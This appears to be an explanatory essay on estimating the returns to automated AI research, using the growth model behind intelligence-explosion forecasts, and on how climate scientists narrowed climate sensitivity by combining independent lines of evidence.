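# Constraining the returns to automated AI research by combining independent lines of evidence

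## What are the returns to automated AI research, and why does their value matter?

The returns to research effort, written r, measure how much a technology improves with more research. In AI research, r is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling cumulative effort therefore doubles quality at r = 1 and quadruples it at r = 2. Software quality means how much AI systems get out of a given amount of computing power. It covers everything except the chips: the model's design, the training method, the preparation of data and the tools around the finished system. Researchers usually track it by training efficiency, which is how little computing power it takes to train a system to a fixed standard.

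Economists have estimated the same ratio for crop yields, computer hardware, medical research and whole economies. It is especially important in AI because better AI systems, unlike better strains of wheat, can do the research that leads to further improvements. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures for the share of research and development work that AI systems at the developer Anthropic did with only high-level human supervision. That share was 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August. If it reaches 100%, better software will mean a larger or more capable research workforce, which will produce still better software. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes what might follow using two terms from the researcher Ajeya Cotra: "foom", in which progress keeps speeding up, and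 "fizzle", in which it fades. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studies the returns to help forecast whether AI capabilities, which have grown rapidly for five years, will start to grow faster.

### The research model

The standard model comes from growth economics. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe productivity in whole economies, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey the ways of fitting it to particular technologies. Chan and colleagues write it as

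dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

where A is software quality, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and E is the research effort at a given moment. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, the percentage gain per month or year, which is easier to reason about:

(dA/dt) / A = A^(−β) E^λ

Doubling effort while software quality stays the same multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers get less than twice as much done, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait on each other's results. Economists call this "stepping on toes". Doubling software quality while effort stays the same multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β). If β is positive, growth slows because researchers have already found the easy ideas and the later ones take more work.

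As long as people do the research, E does not depend on A, and a laboratory with a fixed staff sees its growth rate sink as its software improves. To keep software growing at a steady percentage rate, the laboratory has to keep hiring. Suppose effort grows at a rate g_E and software at a rate g_A. The growth rate of software holds constant only if the gain from added effort, λ g_E, equals the loss from harder ideas, β g_A. So g_A / g_E = λ/β, and this ratio is r. (Under steady growth, yearly effort and cumulative effort double together, so the ratio holds for either.)

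Under full automation, E rises with A. If a software improvement lets each AI researcher run on half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many of them, and research effort doubles. This gives E = kA, where k is a constant that depends on the stock of chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips alone could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if AI systems of expert ability need no more computing power to run than today's systems. When better software makes each AI researcher more capable instead of reducing the computing power it needs, strict proportionality is an assumption, and Chan and colleagues concede that it may be questionable.

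Putting kA in place of E gives

dA/dt = A^(1−β) (kA)^λ = k^λ A^(1+λ−β)

and, after another division by A,

growth rate = k^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r exceeds 1, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as software improves. If λ equals β, the exponent is zero and software grows at a constant percentage rate. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls as software improves, but A keeps rising, as a power of elapsed time instead of exponentially. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) derives the same threshold but uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, so its values of r are not comparable with those in most other papers.

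*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, illustrates the threshold with a numerical example. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling needs six papers, the two systems take three months. If the one after that needs eighteen, four systems take four and a half months. Progress slows because the work triples at each step while the workforce only doubles. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the intervals shrink from 2 months to 1.5 months to a little over 1 month, and infinitely many doublings would take 8 months in total. Both cases have diminishing returns, but progress slows only if the research needed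 for each doubling grows faster than the workforce. The value of r is about 0.63 in the first case and about 1.7 in the second.

### One case on each side of the threshold

Chan and colleagues give an example in which λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Both values are averages of central estimates for three fields of AI research from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). When software doubles, the greater difficulty of finding new ideas cuts the growth rate roughly in half (2^−1.01 ≈ 0.50), while the doubled workforce multiplies it by 2.64 (2^1.40). Together, these effects multiply the growth rate by 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the previous one.

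They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how long software advances alone have been taking to double training efficiency. A tenfold speed-up then needs log₂(10)/0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. Rounding up to nine and adding the shrinking intervals gives 4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9)/(1 − 0.76), or about 17 months. At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

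The 17-month estimate depends on more than r, because the ratio of λ to β determines only whether progress accelerates, while the difference between them determines how quickly. A λ of 1.40 is high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the work they get done, whereas Ord, who reads λ as the stepping-on-toes effect, puts it at 1 or less. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses 0.6. With that value, and r still at 1.39, each doubling would take 89% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would arrive after about 37 months. The estimate also depends on the starting pace, which Chan and colleagues set at today's rate. Forethought expects full automation to immediately multiply the pace of software progress by between 2 and 32, which would shorten every interval by the same factor.

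Forethought's earlier paper gives an example below the threshold, with r = 0.7, λ effectively set to 1 and an initial doubling time of one month. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, and progress becomes much slower only in later years. With the initial doubling time of 4.5 months that Chan and colleagues use, the same assumptions would give three doublings, an eightfold gain, in about 19 months. In the accelerating example, software improves several hundredfold in slightly less time.

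The value of r cannot stay above 1 indefinitely. If it did, software quality in the accelerating example would become infinite after about 19 months, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Computation has physical limits, so r must eventually drop below 1, though Chan and colleagues say it is uncertain how much progress is possible before then. Forethought models this decline by subtracting a fixed amount from r at each doubling until r reaches zero at a ceiling. Its researchers put the ceiling 6 to 16 factors of ten above the first fully automated systems, but admit that this involves a lot of guesswork. In this model, a starting r of 1.2 falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings to the ceiling, and a starting r of 2.4 does so after more than half of them, so a higher starting r makes the acceleration longer as well as faster.

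Ord adds that growth can approach a vertical asymptote only if the time from one generation of AI to the next shrinks towards zero. In the accelerating example, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but training runs for leading models can now take three months or more. Developers might avoid this limit by repeatedly improving a single model after its training, but Chan and colleagues find it unclear how far that could go. Ho and Whitfill worry more generally about applying the growth model to automated research. Economists built it for numbers of researchers and productivity that grow by a few percent a year, whereas an automated workforce could grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments. These problems make the dates it predicts much less reliable than its threshold, which concerns only whether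 the first few doublings get shorter or longer.

### A number that resisted narrowing for decades

Current estimates do not settle even whether r is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's central values for r run from about 1.2 to 1.9, but two of their three 90% ranges extend below 1, and a simple allowance for limited computing power would put all three central values below 1. Forethought judges the fixed-compute returns to be between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. These are the returns when only research labour grows and computing power for experiments stays constant.

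Climate scientists spent decades in a similar position with climate sensitivity, the long-term global warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide. Like r, it summarises a feedback in one number. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat and causes further warming. Clouds also respond to warming, and their response is hard to estimate.

In 1979 the US Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent assessment of the effects of carbon dioxide. Nine scientists led by Jule Charney met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, and wrote the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979). They estimated a warming "near 3℃ with a probable error of 1.5℃", or 1.5 to 4.5 °C (quoted in Monash Lens' *Forty years ago, scientists predicted climate change*).

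Thirty-four years later, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, gave the same range in its 2013 *Summary for Policymakers*, putting climate sensitivity "likely" between 1.5 and 4.5 °C. Its previous report had set the lower end at 2 °C, so the range had widened again. The panel also declined to give a best estimate, because the lines of evidence and the studies it had assessed did not agree on one. (A line of evidence is a body of data and reasoning that constrains a quantity by its own method, with largely its own sources of error.) The IPCC's range does not mean quite the same thing as Charney's, because a probable error traditionally marks an even chance, while the panel uses "likely" for a probability of at least two in three. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020) later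 combined three lines of evidence in one calculation and arrived at a narrower 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C.

### How combining evidence narrows a range

That calculation was Bayesian, meaning it started with a state of belief and revised it by a fixed rule. As a made-up example, suppose that r can take only five values, which all seem equally plausible at first. These starting probabilities, 20% each, are the prior. Then a study reports an estimate of 1.2. The likelihood is the probability of that result under each possible true value. It is highest if r is 1.2 and low if r is 0.4 or 2.0, because the estimate would then be far off. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood in each row, then rescaling so that the column adds up to 100%, gives the posterior, which is the belief after the evidence.

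| True value of r | Prior | Likelihood of the result | Posterior after one study | Posterior after a second, separate study with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.1 | 8% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.3 | 25% | 25% |
| 1.2 | 20% | 0.4 | 33% | 44% |
| 1.6 | 20% | 0.3 | 25% | 25% |
| 2.0 | 20% | 0.1 | 8% | 3% |

The posterior from the first study becomes the prior for the second. The combined probability of the two extreme values falls from 40% to 17% after the first study and to about 6% after the second. The probability that r exceeds 1 changes much less, from 60% to 67% to 72%, because the evidence favors a value close to that threshold.

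The rule works with very little data, but the result then depends heavily on the choice of prior. For several kinds of software, Epoch AI had only a single average growth rate to update on.

Multiplying the two likelihoods is valid only if the studies are conditionally independent, meaning that once the true value of r is known, the error in one study gives no information about the error in the other. Studies with unrelated sources of error seldom miss by the same amount in the same direction, so their agreement is evidence against the extreme values. If the second team had instead reanalysed the first team's data with the same method, it would have got 1.2 whatever the true value of r was. Its result would add no information, so the correct posterior would still be the one after a single study, and multiplying the likelihoods would wrongly give the narrower column.

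Most real cases fall between these two. If n estimates each have an error of size σ, and the errors of any two have a correlation ρ, the error of their average is

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Combining four uncorrelated estimates (ρ = 0) halves the error. If ρ = 0.5, four estimates reduce it by about a fifth, and adding more with the same correlation can reduce it by at most about 30% in total.

Estimates of r may share errors. Ho and Whitfill's values for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models all use published research as a stand-in for research effort, so a fault in that measure could bias all three in the same direction. Forethought reached its median of 1.2 by starting from an Epoch AI estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusting it up and down. Chan and colleagues took the inputs for their worked example from Ho and Whitfill. Treating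 each of these as separate confirmation would count some of the same data more than once.

The climate method could narrow the current estimate, which straddles 1, only if the lines of evidence on AI research had errors as independent as those in the climate case. A narrower range would be most useful if it fell entirely on one side of 1. A range of 0.9 to 1.3, for example, would be far tighter than any published so far but would still leave open whether automated research speeds up or fades.

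## How did climate scientists combine separate kinds of evidence?

The disagreement that kept the IPCC from giving a best estimate in 2013 also prompted the work that narrowed the range. In March 2015 the World Climate Research Programme, an international coordinating body, brought just over thirty experts to Schloss Ringberg in southern Germany for a week-long workshop. Stevens, Abe-Ouchi and colleagues (2015) explain in *Ringberg15*, the workshop's report, that the organisers had seen different lines of argument lead to different estimates. Researchers who applied simple energy-budget equations to the thermometer record were getting low values, which influenced the IPCC's decision to lower the bottom of its range. Some of these values looked incompatible with results from models that simulate the atmosphere and oceans in detail, but the IPCC's timetable made it hard to find out why.

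The estimates discussed at Ringberg differed but overlapped. The thermometer record appeared to put climate sensitivity between 1 and 4 °C, and a review of ancient climates put it between 2.2 and 4.8 °C with 68% probability. Participants who studied individual feedbacks found it hard to explain a value well below 2 °C or far above 4 to 5 °C, though a few thought 1.5 °C or 6 °C remained possible. Some participants thought that combining overlapping, independent estimates could narrow the range.

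### Storylines for extreme values

Workshop participants urged researchers to develop physical explanations for a sensitivity below 2 °C or above 4 °C and test them against observations. They thought only clouds could produce either extreme, because they considered the other feedbacks well understood. A low sensitivity would require some change in clouds to cancel the extra warming that researchers expect as high clouds rise. They thought a high sensitivity would most plausibly occur if low clouds over the oceans dried out as the planet warmed and reflected less sunlight.

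In 2016 Bjorn Stevens, Steven Sherwood, Sandrine Bony and Mark Webb, who had all helped write the workshop report, developed this recommendation into a general strategy. They set out what would have to be true for climate sensitivity to be very high or very low, and called each such account a storyline. A storyline has to account for all the evidence at once. If sensitivity is 1.5 °C, for example, the storyline must explain why cloud observations, the thermometer record and the ice ages all suggest a higher value. If researchers can rule out every possible explanation for even one of these discrepancies, the storyline fails, even if weaker evidence is consistent with it. *Assembling the climate story*, a review of storyline research, describes this as reasoning by refutation.

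An extreme value can be unlikely even when no part of its storyline is absurd. If the storyline needs three unrelated surprises, each with a one-in-five chance, the chance of all three is below 1%. Writing out the storyline also helps researchers identify which measurements would do most to rule it out.

The Ringberg participants asked for a community assessment by 2019, forty years after Charney's. *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* appeared in July 2020, with Sherwood and Webb as the first two of its 25 authors. It combined storylines with a formal probability calculation. Sherwood and colleagues considered a sound qualitative understanding of the evidence at least as important as the probabilities.

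### One target for every line of evidence

Before combining any estimates, the team had to make sure they all referred to the same quantity. Charney's group had used "climate sensitivity" to mean the final warming in a model whose ice sheets and vegetation stay fixed. Other researchers used it for the final warming with more of the Earth system free to respond, or for the value implied by the warming so far. The team thought these different definitions had made estimates seem to conflict when they were physically compatible.

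Sherwood and colleagues chose a single quantity to estimate, S, and defined it with a thought experiment. Carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples, and researchers plot Earth's energy imbalance (the energy it absorbs minus the energy it sends back to space) against its surface temperature over the next 150 years. The imbalance shrinks as the planet warms. A straight line through the points, extended until the imbalance reaches zero, gives the long-term warming from two doublings of carbon dioxide. S is half of that warming.

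This definition was a practical compromise, because modelling groups routinely simulate the experiment, whereas a simulation that runs until the climate fully settles takes more than a thousand model years. The 150-year period is also close to the one that matters most for people alive now. Across climate models, S correlates at 0.95 with predicted warming for this century under high emissions. In the models that have run for long enough, the final warming from one doubling of CO2 averages only 6% more than S, so the choice of definition makes little difference.

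S follows from Earth's energy budget. A forcing is the change in the energy balance, in watts per square metre (W/m²), that a disturbance causes before the surface has warmed. Doubling carbon dioxide causes a forcing F of about 4.0 W/m². As the planet warms, its net energy intake changes by Λ for each degree, where Λ is the climate feedback parameter. Λ is negative because a warmer planet sends more energy to space. Warming stops when this response cancels the forcing, so that F + ΛS = 0, and therefore

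S = −F/Λ

If Λ is −1.30 W/m² per degree, S is 4.0/1.30, or about 3.1 °C.

Nobody can observe the quadrupling experiment, so Sherwood and colleagues had to infer Λ from climate changes that happened under other conditions. Most earlier studies assumed that Λ was the same under all these conditions. The team instead added corrections, each with its own uncertainty, to convert the apparent value from each period into the value that defines S.

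One correction allows for state dependence, the possibility that feedbacks differ in strength in a much colder or warmer world. An icy planet, for example, has more snow and ice that can melt. Another correction allows for slow equilibration, because ancient climates had thousands of years to settle, while S covers only the first 150 years of the response. The team therefore divided sensitivities from ancient climates by 1.06 ± 0.20.

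The remaining correction is for the pattern effect, in which the same average warming can change Earth's energy balance by different amounts depending on where it occurs. In recent decades the warmest parts of the tropical oceans have warmed more than the cooler parts. This has increased low cloud cover, which reflects sunlight and has held back some of the warming. If the pattern is temporary, as the team expected, the warming so far makes the climate look less sensitive than it is.

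### What each line of evidence measures

The process line of evidence is based on the physics of the present climate. Researchers estimate each feedback separately, using satellite observations, climate models, detailed cloud simulations and basic theory, then add the estimates together. In the table below, the ± values are standard deviations, and the last column shows S at each stage of the addition.

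| Feedback | Contribution to Λ (W/m² per °C) | S with the feedbacks so far |
|---|---|---|
| A warmer planet radiates more energy | −3.20 ± 0.10 | 1.3 °C |
| Warmer air holds more water vapour, and its temperature profile changes | +1.15 ± 0.15 | 2.0 °C |
| Snow and ice shrink and reflect less sunlight | +0.30 ± 0.15 | 2.3 °C |
| Clouds change | +0.45 ± 0.33 | 3.1 °C |
| The stratosphere and the composition of the air change | 0.00 ± 0.18 | 3.1 °C |
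| **Total** | **−1.30 ± 0.44** | **3.1 °C** |

Clouds account for more than half of the variance in the total. To reduce that uncertainty, the team divided clouds into six types, such as high clouds and low clouds over tropical oceans, and assessed each type separately.

S depends on the inverse of Λ, so equal errors in Λ have unequal effects on S. An error of one standard deviation towards stronger damping lowers S from 3.1 to 2.3 °C, but the same error towards weaker damping raises it to almost 4.7 °C. Process evidence is therefore better at excluding low values of S than high ones. With the other feedbacks at their central estimates, S can fall below 2 °C only if clouds reduce warming overall, and the observations and simulations indicate that they increase it. An S of 4.5 °C, however, requires a cloud feedback only about 1.2 standard deviations above the central estimate.

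The historical line compares the years 1861–1880 with 2006–2018. Between these periods the surface warmed by 1.03 °C, and the planet's energy imbalance, which scientists infer mainly from the heat stored in the oceans, grew by about 0.6 W/m². The sensitivity that this warming implies is

S_hist = F × ΔT / (ΔF − ΔN)

where ΔT is the warming, ΔF the change in forcing and ΔN the change in the imbalance. The denominator is the part of the forcing that the warming has already cancelled.

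The forcing is by far the least certain of these quantities. Greenhouse gases have a well-known warming effect, but aerosols, the fine particles from burning fuel and other sources, have offset an uncertain part of it by reflecting sunlight and altering clouds. The team's median for the total forcing was 1.83 W/m², with a 90% range from about zero to 2.71. If aerosols have cooled the climate strongly, a small net forcing produced all the observed warming, and the climate must be very sensitive. The team avoided studies that estimate aerosol cooling from the observed warming, because using their results to interpret that same warming would be circular.

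Without a pattern correction, the historical likelihood peaks at 2.5 °C, which corresponds to a Λ of −1.6. To estimate the correction, researchers ran atmospheric models with observed ocean temperatures and compared the feedbacks with those in the quadrupling experiment. The team then added 0.5 to Λ, with a 90% range of 0 to 1. That makes Λ about −1.1 and S about 3.6 °C. The full likelihood, which allows for all the uncertainties, peaks at 3.8 °C. The thermometer record had seemed to support a low sensitivity partly because earlier studies treated S_hist as S, and this accounts for part of the conflict that had worried the Ringberg organisers.

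The correction also weakened the evidence against high values. Even an S of 20 °C has more than a fifth of the peak likelihood. But the historical evidence against low values is strong. About 1 °C of warming has already happened, although the forcing behind it was almost certainly smaller than that from a doubling of CO2 and the oceans are still absorbing heat. A sensitivity of 1.5 °C or less can hardly explain this.

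The evidence from ancient climates comes from two periods when temperatures differed from today's for thousands of years, long enough for the energy imbalance to become negligible. During the mid-Pliocene warm period, 3.3 to 3.0 million years ago, the planet was roughly 3 °C warmer than before industrialisation, and the air contained about 375 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 284 in 1850. Scientists infer the Pliocene concentration from the chemistry of fossil shells. The Pliocene likelihood for climate sensitivity peaks at about 3.2 °C, but it is broad because the temperature, greenhouse gas concentrations and ice sheet size are uncertain. The other period is the Last Glacial Maximum, the coldest part of the most recent ice age, about 20,000 years ago. Air bubbles in Antarctic ice preserve carbon dioxide and methane from that time, so the forcing from these gases is much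 better known than for the Pliocene.

### A worked example from the last ice age

Most published estimates put the Last Glacial Maximum 3 to 7 °C below the pre-industrial temperature, and Sherwood and colleagues used 5 ± 1 °C. They then added up the forcings. Carbon dioxide, at 190 parts per million, contributed −2.27 W/m². Lower methane and nitrous oxide contributed −0.85, large northern ice sheets −3.2, sparser vegetation −1.1 and a dustier atmosphere −1.0. Ice sheets grow and shrink in response to temperature, so over thousands of years they are a feedback. But S covers only 150 years, so the team counted them as a forcing.

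The total is −8.43 W/m². The uncertainties of the components combine to ±1.4, which the team widened to ±2, partly because the effects of several large forcings may not simply add up. Dividing the forcing by the temperature change gives

Λ = −8.43/5 = −1.69

and so

S = 4.0/1.69 = 2.4 °C

This naive estimate assumes that feedbacks in the ice age were as strong as today's. Most studies suggest that feedbacks in a glacial climate damp temperature changes more strongly. The team assumed that Λ was about 0.5 lower at the depth of the ice age than now, which makes it 0.25 lower on average over the cooling. Removing this difference changes Λ from −1.69 to −1.44 and raises the estimate to 2.8 °C. Dividing by 1.06 to account for slow equilibration then lowers it to 2.6 °C. The published likelihood peaks at 2.5 °C because it averages over the possible values of every input instead of using only the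 central ones.

The corrections nearly cancel, so the peak moves by only about 0.1 °C, but they make the likelihood considerably wider. The difference in Λ between the ice age and today might be zero or 1.0, which is twice the central assumption. With all other inputs at their central values, S is 2.2 °C if the difference is zero and 3.2 °C if it is 1.0. The final likelihood is about a tenth of its peak value at 1 °C and about a third at 6 °C. Without the corrections, a study would have reported almost the same best estimate with too much confidence.

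The likelihood falls on both sides because the storylines for a very low or very high S require unlikely conditions. For S to be 1 °C, the ice age would have to have been only 3 °C colder, at the edge of the published estimates. The forcing from the ice sheets would also have to have been about −8 W/m², while typical estimates run from −2 to −4. For S to be 6 °C, the planet would have to have been about 7 °C colder, and the ice sheets and other forcings besides carbon dioxide would have to have had less than half the effect that most studies find. Strong state dependence could replace some of the conditions for a high S, which is one reason the likelihood falls more slowly at the upper end.

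### Multiplying the evidence

The team combined the three lines with Bayes' rule. To a good approximation, the calculation is

p(Λ | all evidence) ∝ p(Λ | process evidence) × p(historical evidence | Λ) × p(ancient evidence | Λ)

The vertical bar means "given", and the symbol ∝ means that the result still needs rescaling. The historical and ancient terms are the likelihoods of the observed temperature changes. The process term is already a probability distribution for Λ, because it comes from adding up separate estimates of the feedbacks. It includes a prior that treats all values of each feedback, positive or negative, as equally plausible over a very wide range. Earlier studies that used only the historical or ancient record had an assumed prior for sensitivity in place of the process term.

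A simplified example with two lines of evidence shows the effect of multiplying. The process distribution for Λ is −1.30 ± 0.44, and Sherwood and colleagues approximate the historical likelihood as −1.07 ± 0.55. Multiplying these two bell curves gives a third, centred at −1.21 with a standard deviation of 0.34. It is narrower than either and lies closer to the process estimate, which is the more precise of the two.

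For the full calculation, the team's program drew random values for every uncertain quantity (the feedbacks, the forcings and the corrections), in up to 20 billion combinations. For each combination, it calculated S and predicted the temperature changes since the 19th century, in the ice age and in the Pliocene. It gave more weight to combinations whose predictions matched the observations, and the weighted distribution of S became the posterior. Each combination used the same value of F, the forcing from carbon dioxide, for all three lines of evidence, so an error in F affected them consistently. Apart from such shared quantities, the team treated errors in the three lines as independent and tested that assumption separately.

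When likelihoods are multiplied, two lines of evidence can favor very different values of S without conflicting. Sherwood and colleagues give the example of one line that shows S to be above 3 °C and another that puts it between 0 and 4 °C. Both can be correct, and together they place S between 3 and 4 °C. The lines would conflict only if every value of S were incompatible with at least one of them, and the scientists would then have to look for a mistake. In the actual assessment, the likelihood peaks at 3.8 °C for the historical record and about 2.5 °C for ancient climates, but both lines are compatible with values around 3 °C.

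### The range and what set its limits

In the team's main calculation, called the Baseline, S has a median of 3.1 °C, a 66% range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C, and a 5–95% range of 2.3 to 4.7 °C. The 66% range is less than half as wide as the IPCC's 1.5 to 4.5 °C, mostly because its lower end is higher. The probability that S is below 1.5 °C is negligible, and the probability that it is above 4.5 °C is 7%. The team presented the Baseline as a calculation with explicit assumptions that others could change, not as a consensus estimate. When the team tried other assumptions it considered plausible, the 66% range stayed within 2.3 to 4.5 °C.

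All three lines of evidence count against both extremely low and extremely high values of S, as the storylines in the assessment's conclusions show. For S to take either extreme value, at least one statement in every row of the relevant column would have to be true.

| Line of evidence | Needed for S of about 1.5 °C or less | Needed for S above 4.5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Clouds reduce warming, contrary to satellite observations and detailed simulations | Clouds increase warming more than satellite observations and detailed simulations indicate |
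| Historical | Aerosols have caused almost no cooling, or they have cooled modestly and the uneven ocean warming is permanent | Aerosols have cooled the planet about as much as is plausible, or the pattern of ocean warming has hidden an unusually large amount of warming |
| Ancient climates | The ice age was less cold and the Pliocene less warm than reconstructions indicate, or sensitivity changes unexpectedly in warmer climates and the forcings were larger than estimated | Ice sheets and dust cooled the ice-age planet much less than expected, or feedbacks were much weaker in cold climates but about the same in warm ones |

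The historical record gave the strongest evidence against low values of climate sensitivity, because more warming has already occurred than low values can easily explain. Ancient climates, especially the Last Glacial Maximum, gave the strongest evidence against high values, because a very sensitive planet should have cooled by more than 5 °C under such a large forcing. Without any ancient evidence, the 95th percentile would rise from 4.7 to 6.4 °C. Neither the historical record nor the ice-age evidence could have produced the narrow range alone, because the historical record sets almost no upper limit and the ice-age evidence would have left low values much more plausible.

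The IPCC's next major report, in 2021, drew on the assessment and again gave a best estimate of climate sensitivity, 3 °C. It judged the value "likely" to be between 2.5 and 4 °C and "very likely" (at least 90% probability) to be between 2 and 5 °C. These figures refer to the final warming from one doubling. The Baseline gives a similar 66% range for this warming, 2.6 to 4.1 °C. Sherwood and Forest (2024) note that expert views had changed little for many years before the IPCC concluded that sensitivity was much better known.

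The IPCC reached its range differently, because it also gave weight to emergent constraints, which are relationships across a set of climate models between sensitivity and something scientists can measure. According to *The radiative feedback continuum from Snowball Earth to an ice-free hothouse*, emergent constraints based partly on ancient temperatures were the IPCC's strongest evidence against high sensitivity. Sherwood's team had left emergent constraints based on the present climate out of its Baseline because they might share errors with the process evidence.

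The IPCC also combined its evidence through expert judgement instead of multiplying likelihoods. *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, which revises the ice-age evidence, points out that nobody can recalculate such a qualitative assessment when an input changes. Researchers can recalculate the Bayesian estimate. *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* replaces the estimate for a single cloud feedback, keeps all the other terms the same and computes a new range.

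## How did they handle evidence that was not independent?

The Baseline range of 2.6 to 3.9 °C comes from multiplying the likelihoods from three lines of evidence as if their errors were unrelated. Some overlap is unavoidable, because climate scientists talk to each other, use many of the same models and know the same temperature record. Sherwood and colleagues therefore searched for errors that could affect more than one line, worked out which way each would shift the estimate, and tested how far the range would widen.

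### What conditional independence means

Let A be one observation, such as the warming of the 20th century, and B another, such as the coldness of the last ice age. The two are conditionally independent given S if

p(A and B | S) = p(A | S) × p(B | S)

This equation is what allows researchers to multiply likelihoods. An equivalent form is easier to check:

p(A | B, S) = p(A | S)

This means that anyone who already knows S learns nothing more about A from B. The condition "given S" is essential because a very sensitive planet would have cooled a lot in the ice age and warmed a lot in the 20th century. The two observations are therefore related through S, which is why both are evidence about it. Multiplying gives the wrong answer only if they are still related once S is known.

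Annan and Hargreaves (2017), in *On the meaning of independence in climate science*, show how to test for conditional independence with a simple model of the planet's energy balance. They ran the model many times with S fixed at 3.5 °C and varied the other inputs, including the cooling from modern aerosols and from ice-age dust. The model predicted 20th-century warming of 0.85 ± 0.4 °C. They then checked whether the ice-age temperature in each run helped to predict how far that run's 20th-century warming was from 0.85 °C. It did not, so the ice-age temperature and 20th-century warming were conditionally independent in this model.

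Next they assumed that ice-age dust and modern aerosols had the same cooling effect, which is conceivable because both influence clouds. Now the misses correlated strongly with the ice-age temperature. If the shared effect is −0.5 W/m² instead of the expected −1, the ice age in their model is 6.1 °C colder than the pre-industrial climate instead of 6.6 °C, and the 20th century warms by about 1.3 °C instead of 0.85 °C. Each likelihood on its own was unchanged, so a researcher who examined the lines one at a time could not have noticed the link.

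Independence also depends on what a researcher knows. We cannot observe an Earth with a different climate sensitivity, S, so the likelihoods for other values of S have to come from models. Annan and Hargreaves conclude that "ignorance implies independence", meaning that someone who has no idea how one piece of evidence could help predict another should treat the two as independent. That is sound probability theory, but it makes independence the easiest assumption for anyone who has not looked hard for shared errors.

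### What shared errors cost

Sherwood and colleagues describe a thermometer whose error has a standard deviation of 2 °C. A matching reading from an equally precise infrared sensor cuts the error to 1.4 °C, while a second reading from the same thermometer leaves it at 2 °C. With a reading from another thermometer by the same manufacturer, the error is somewhere in between, and nobody can tell where without knowing what causes these thermometers' errors.

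The earlier formula for the combined error follows from a few lines of algebra. Suppose n estimates each have an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation c (written ρ before). The variance of their sum consists of n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of cσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

σ²(1 + (n − 1)c)/n

The square root of this is the combined error, which the table gives for three estimates. The last column shows how often a supposed 66% range would contain the true value if the errors followed a bell curve and the researcher had wrongly assumed c was zero.

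| Correlation c | Combined error | Equivalent number of independent estimates | True coverage of a "66%" range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58σ | 3 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 0.82σ | 1.5 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.93σ | 1.15 | 45% |

At a correlation of 0.8, the second and third estimates together add only about 15% of what one independent estimate would. The same arithmetic applies to any set of estimates that share a weakness, including estimates of r that use published papers to measure research effort.

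Agreement among climate models can be misleading. Annan and Hargreaves point out that running one model 30 times gives the same answer 30 times, whether the model is good or bad. Different models share computer code and theory, so their agreement may be partly repetition. The models also make similar mistakes in similar places, and their average does not converge on the real climate as more models are added. The average of the 19 models in one international comparison would put climate sensitivity at 3.2 ± 0.3 °C with 95% confidence only if their errors were independent.

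Shared causes can also reduce uncertainty. If c is negative, an error that pushes one estimate up tends to push another down, and averaging cancels part of it. Two estimates with a correlation of −0.5 have a combined error of 0.5σ, the same as four independent estimates. In the dust example, a researcher who expected normal aerosol cooling would infer too high a sensitivity from the 20th century and too low a sensitivity from the ice age.

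### The dispute over combining evidence

Climate scientists had already disagreed for years about whether their lines of evidence were independent. By 2005 most studies put the most likely climate sensitivity near 3 °C, but few could exclude 6 °C with 95% confidence. In *Using multiple observationally-based constraints to estimate climate sensitivity*, Annan and Hargreaves (2006) argued that this was because each study used only a small part of what scientists knew, which amounted to assuming that the rest contained no useful information.

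They summarised three lines of evidence, each of which allowed high values:

| Evidence | Most likely sensitivity | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 20th-century warming | 3 °C | 1 to 10 °C |
| Cooling after volcanic eruptions | 3 °C | 1.5 to 6 °C |
| Last Glacial Maximum | 2.7 °C | −0.6 to 6.1 °C |
| **All three multiplied** | **2.9 °C** | **1.7 to 4.9 °C** |

Combining the evidence gave a probability of less than 5% that climate sensitivity was above 4.5 °C. The volcanic eruptions and the warming trend both came from the 20th century, so Annan and Hargreaves checked whether they had counted some data twice. Dropping the warming trend altogether raised the 95% limit only from 4.5 to 4.7 °C. They left two other kinds of evidence out of their analysis, partly because both depended on models that might have similar biases.

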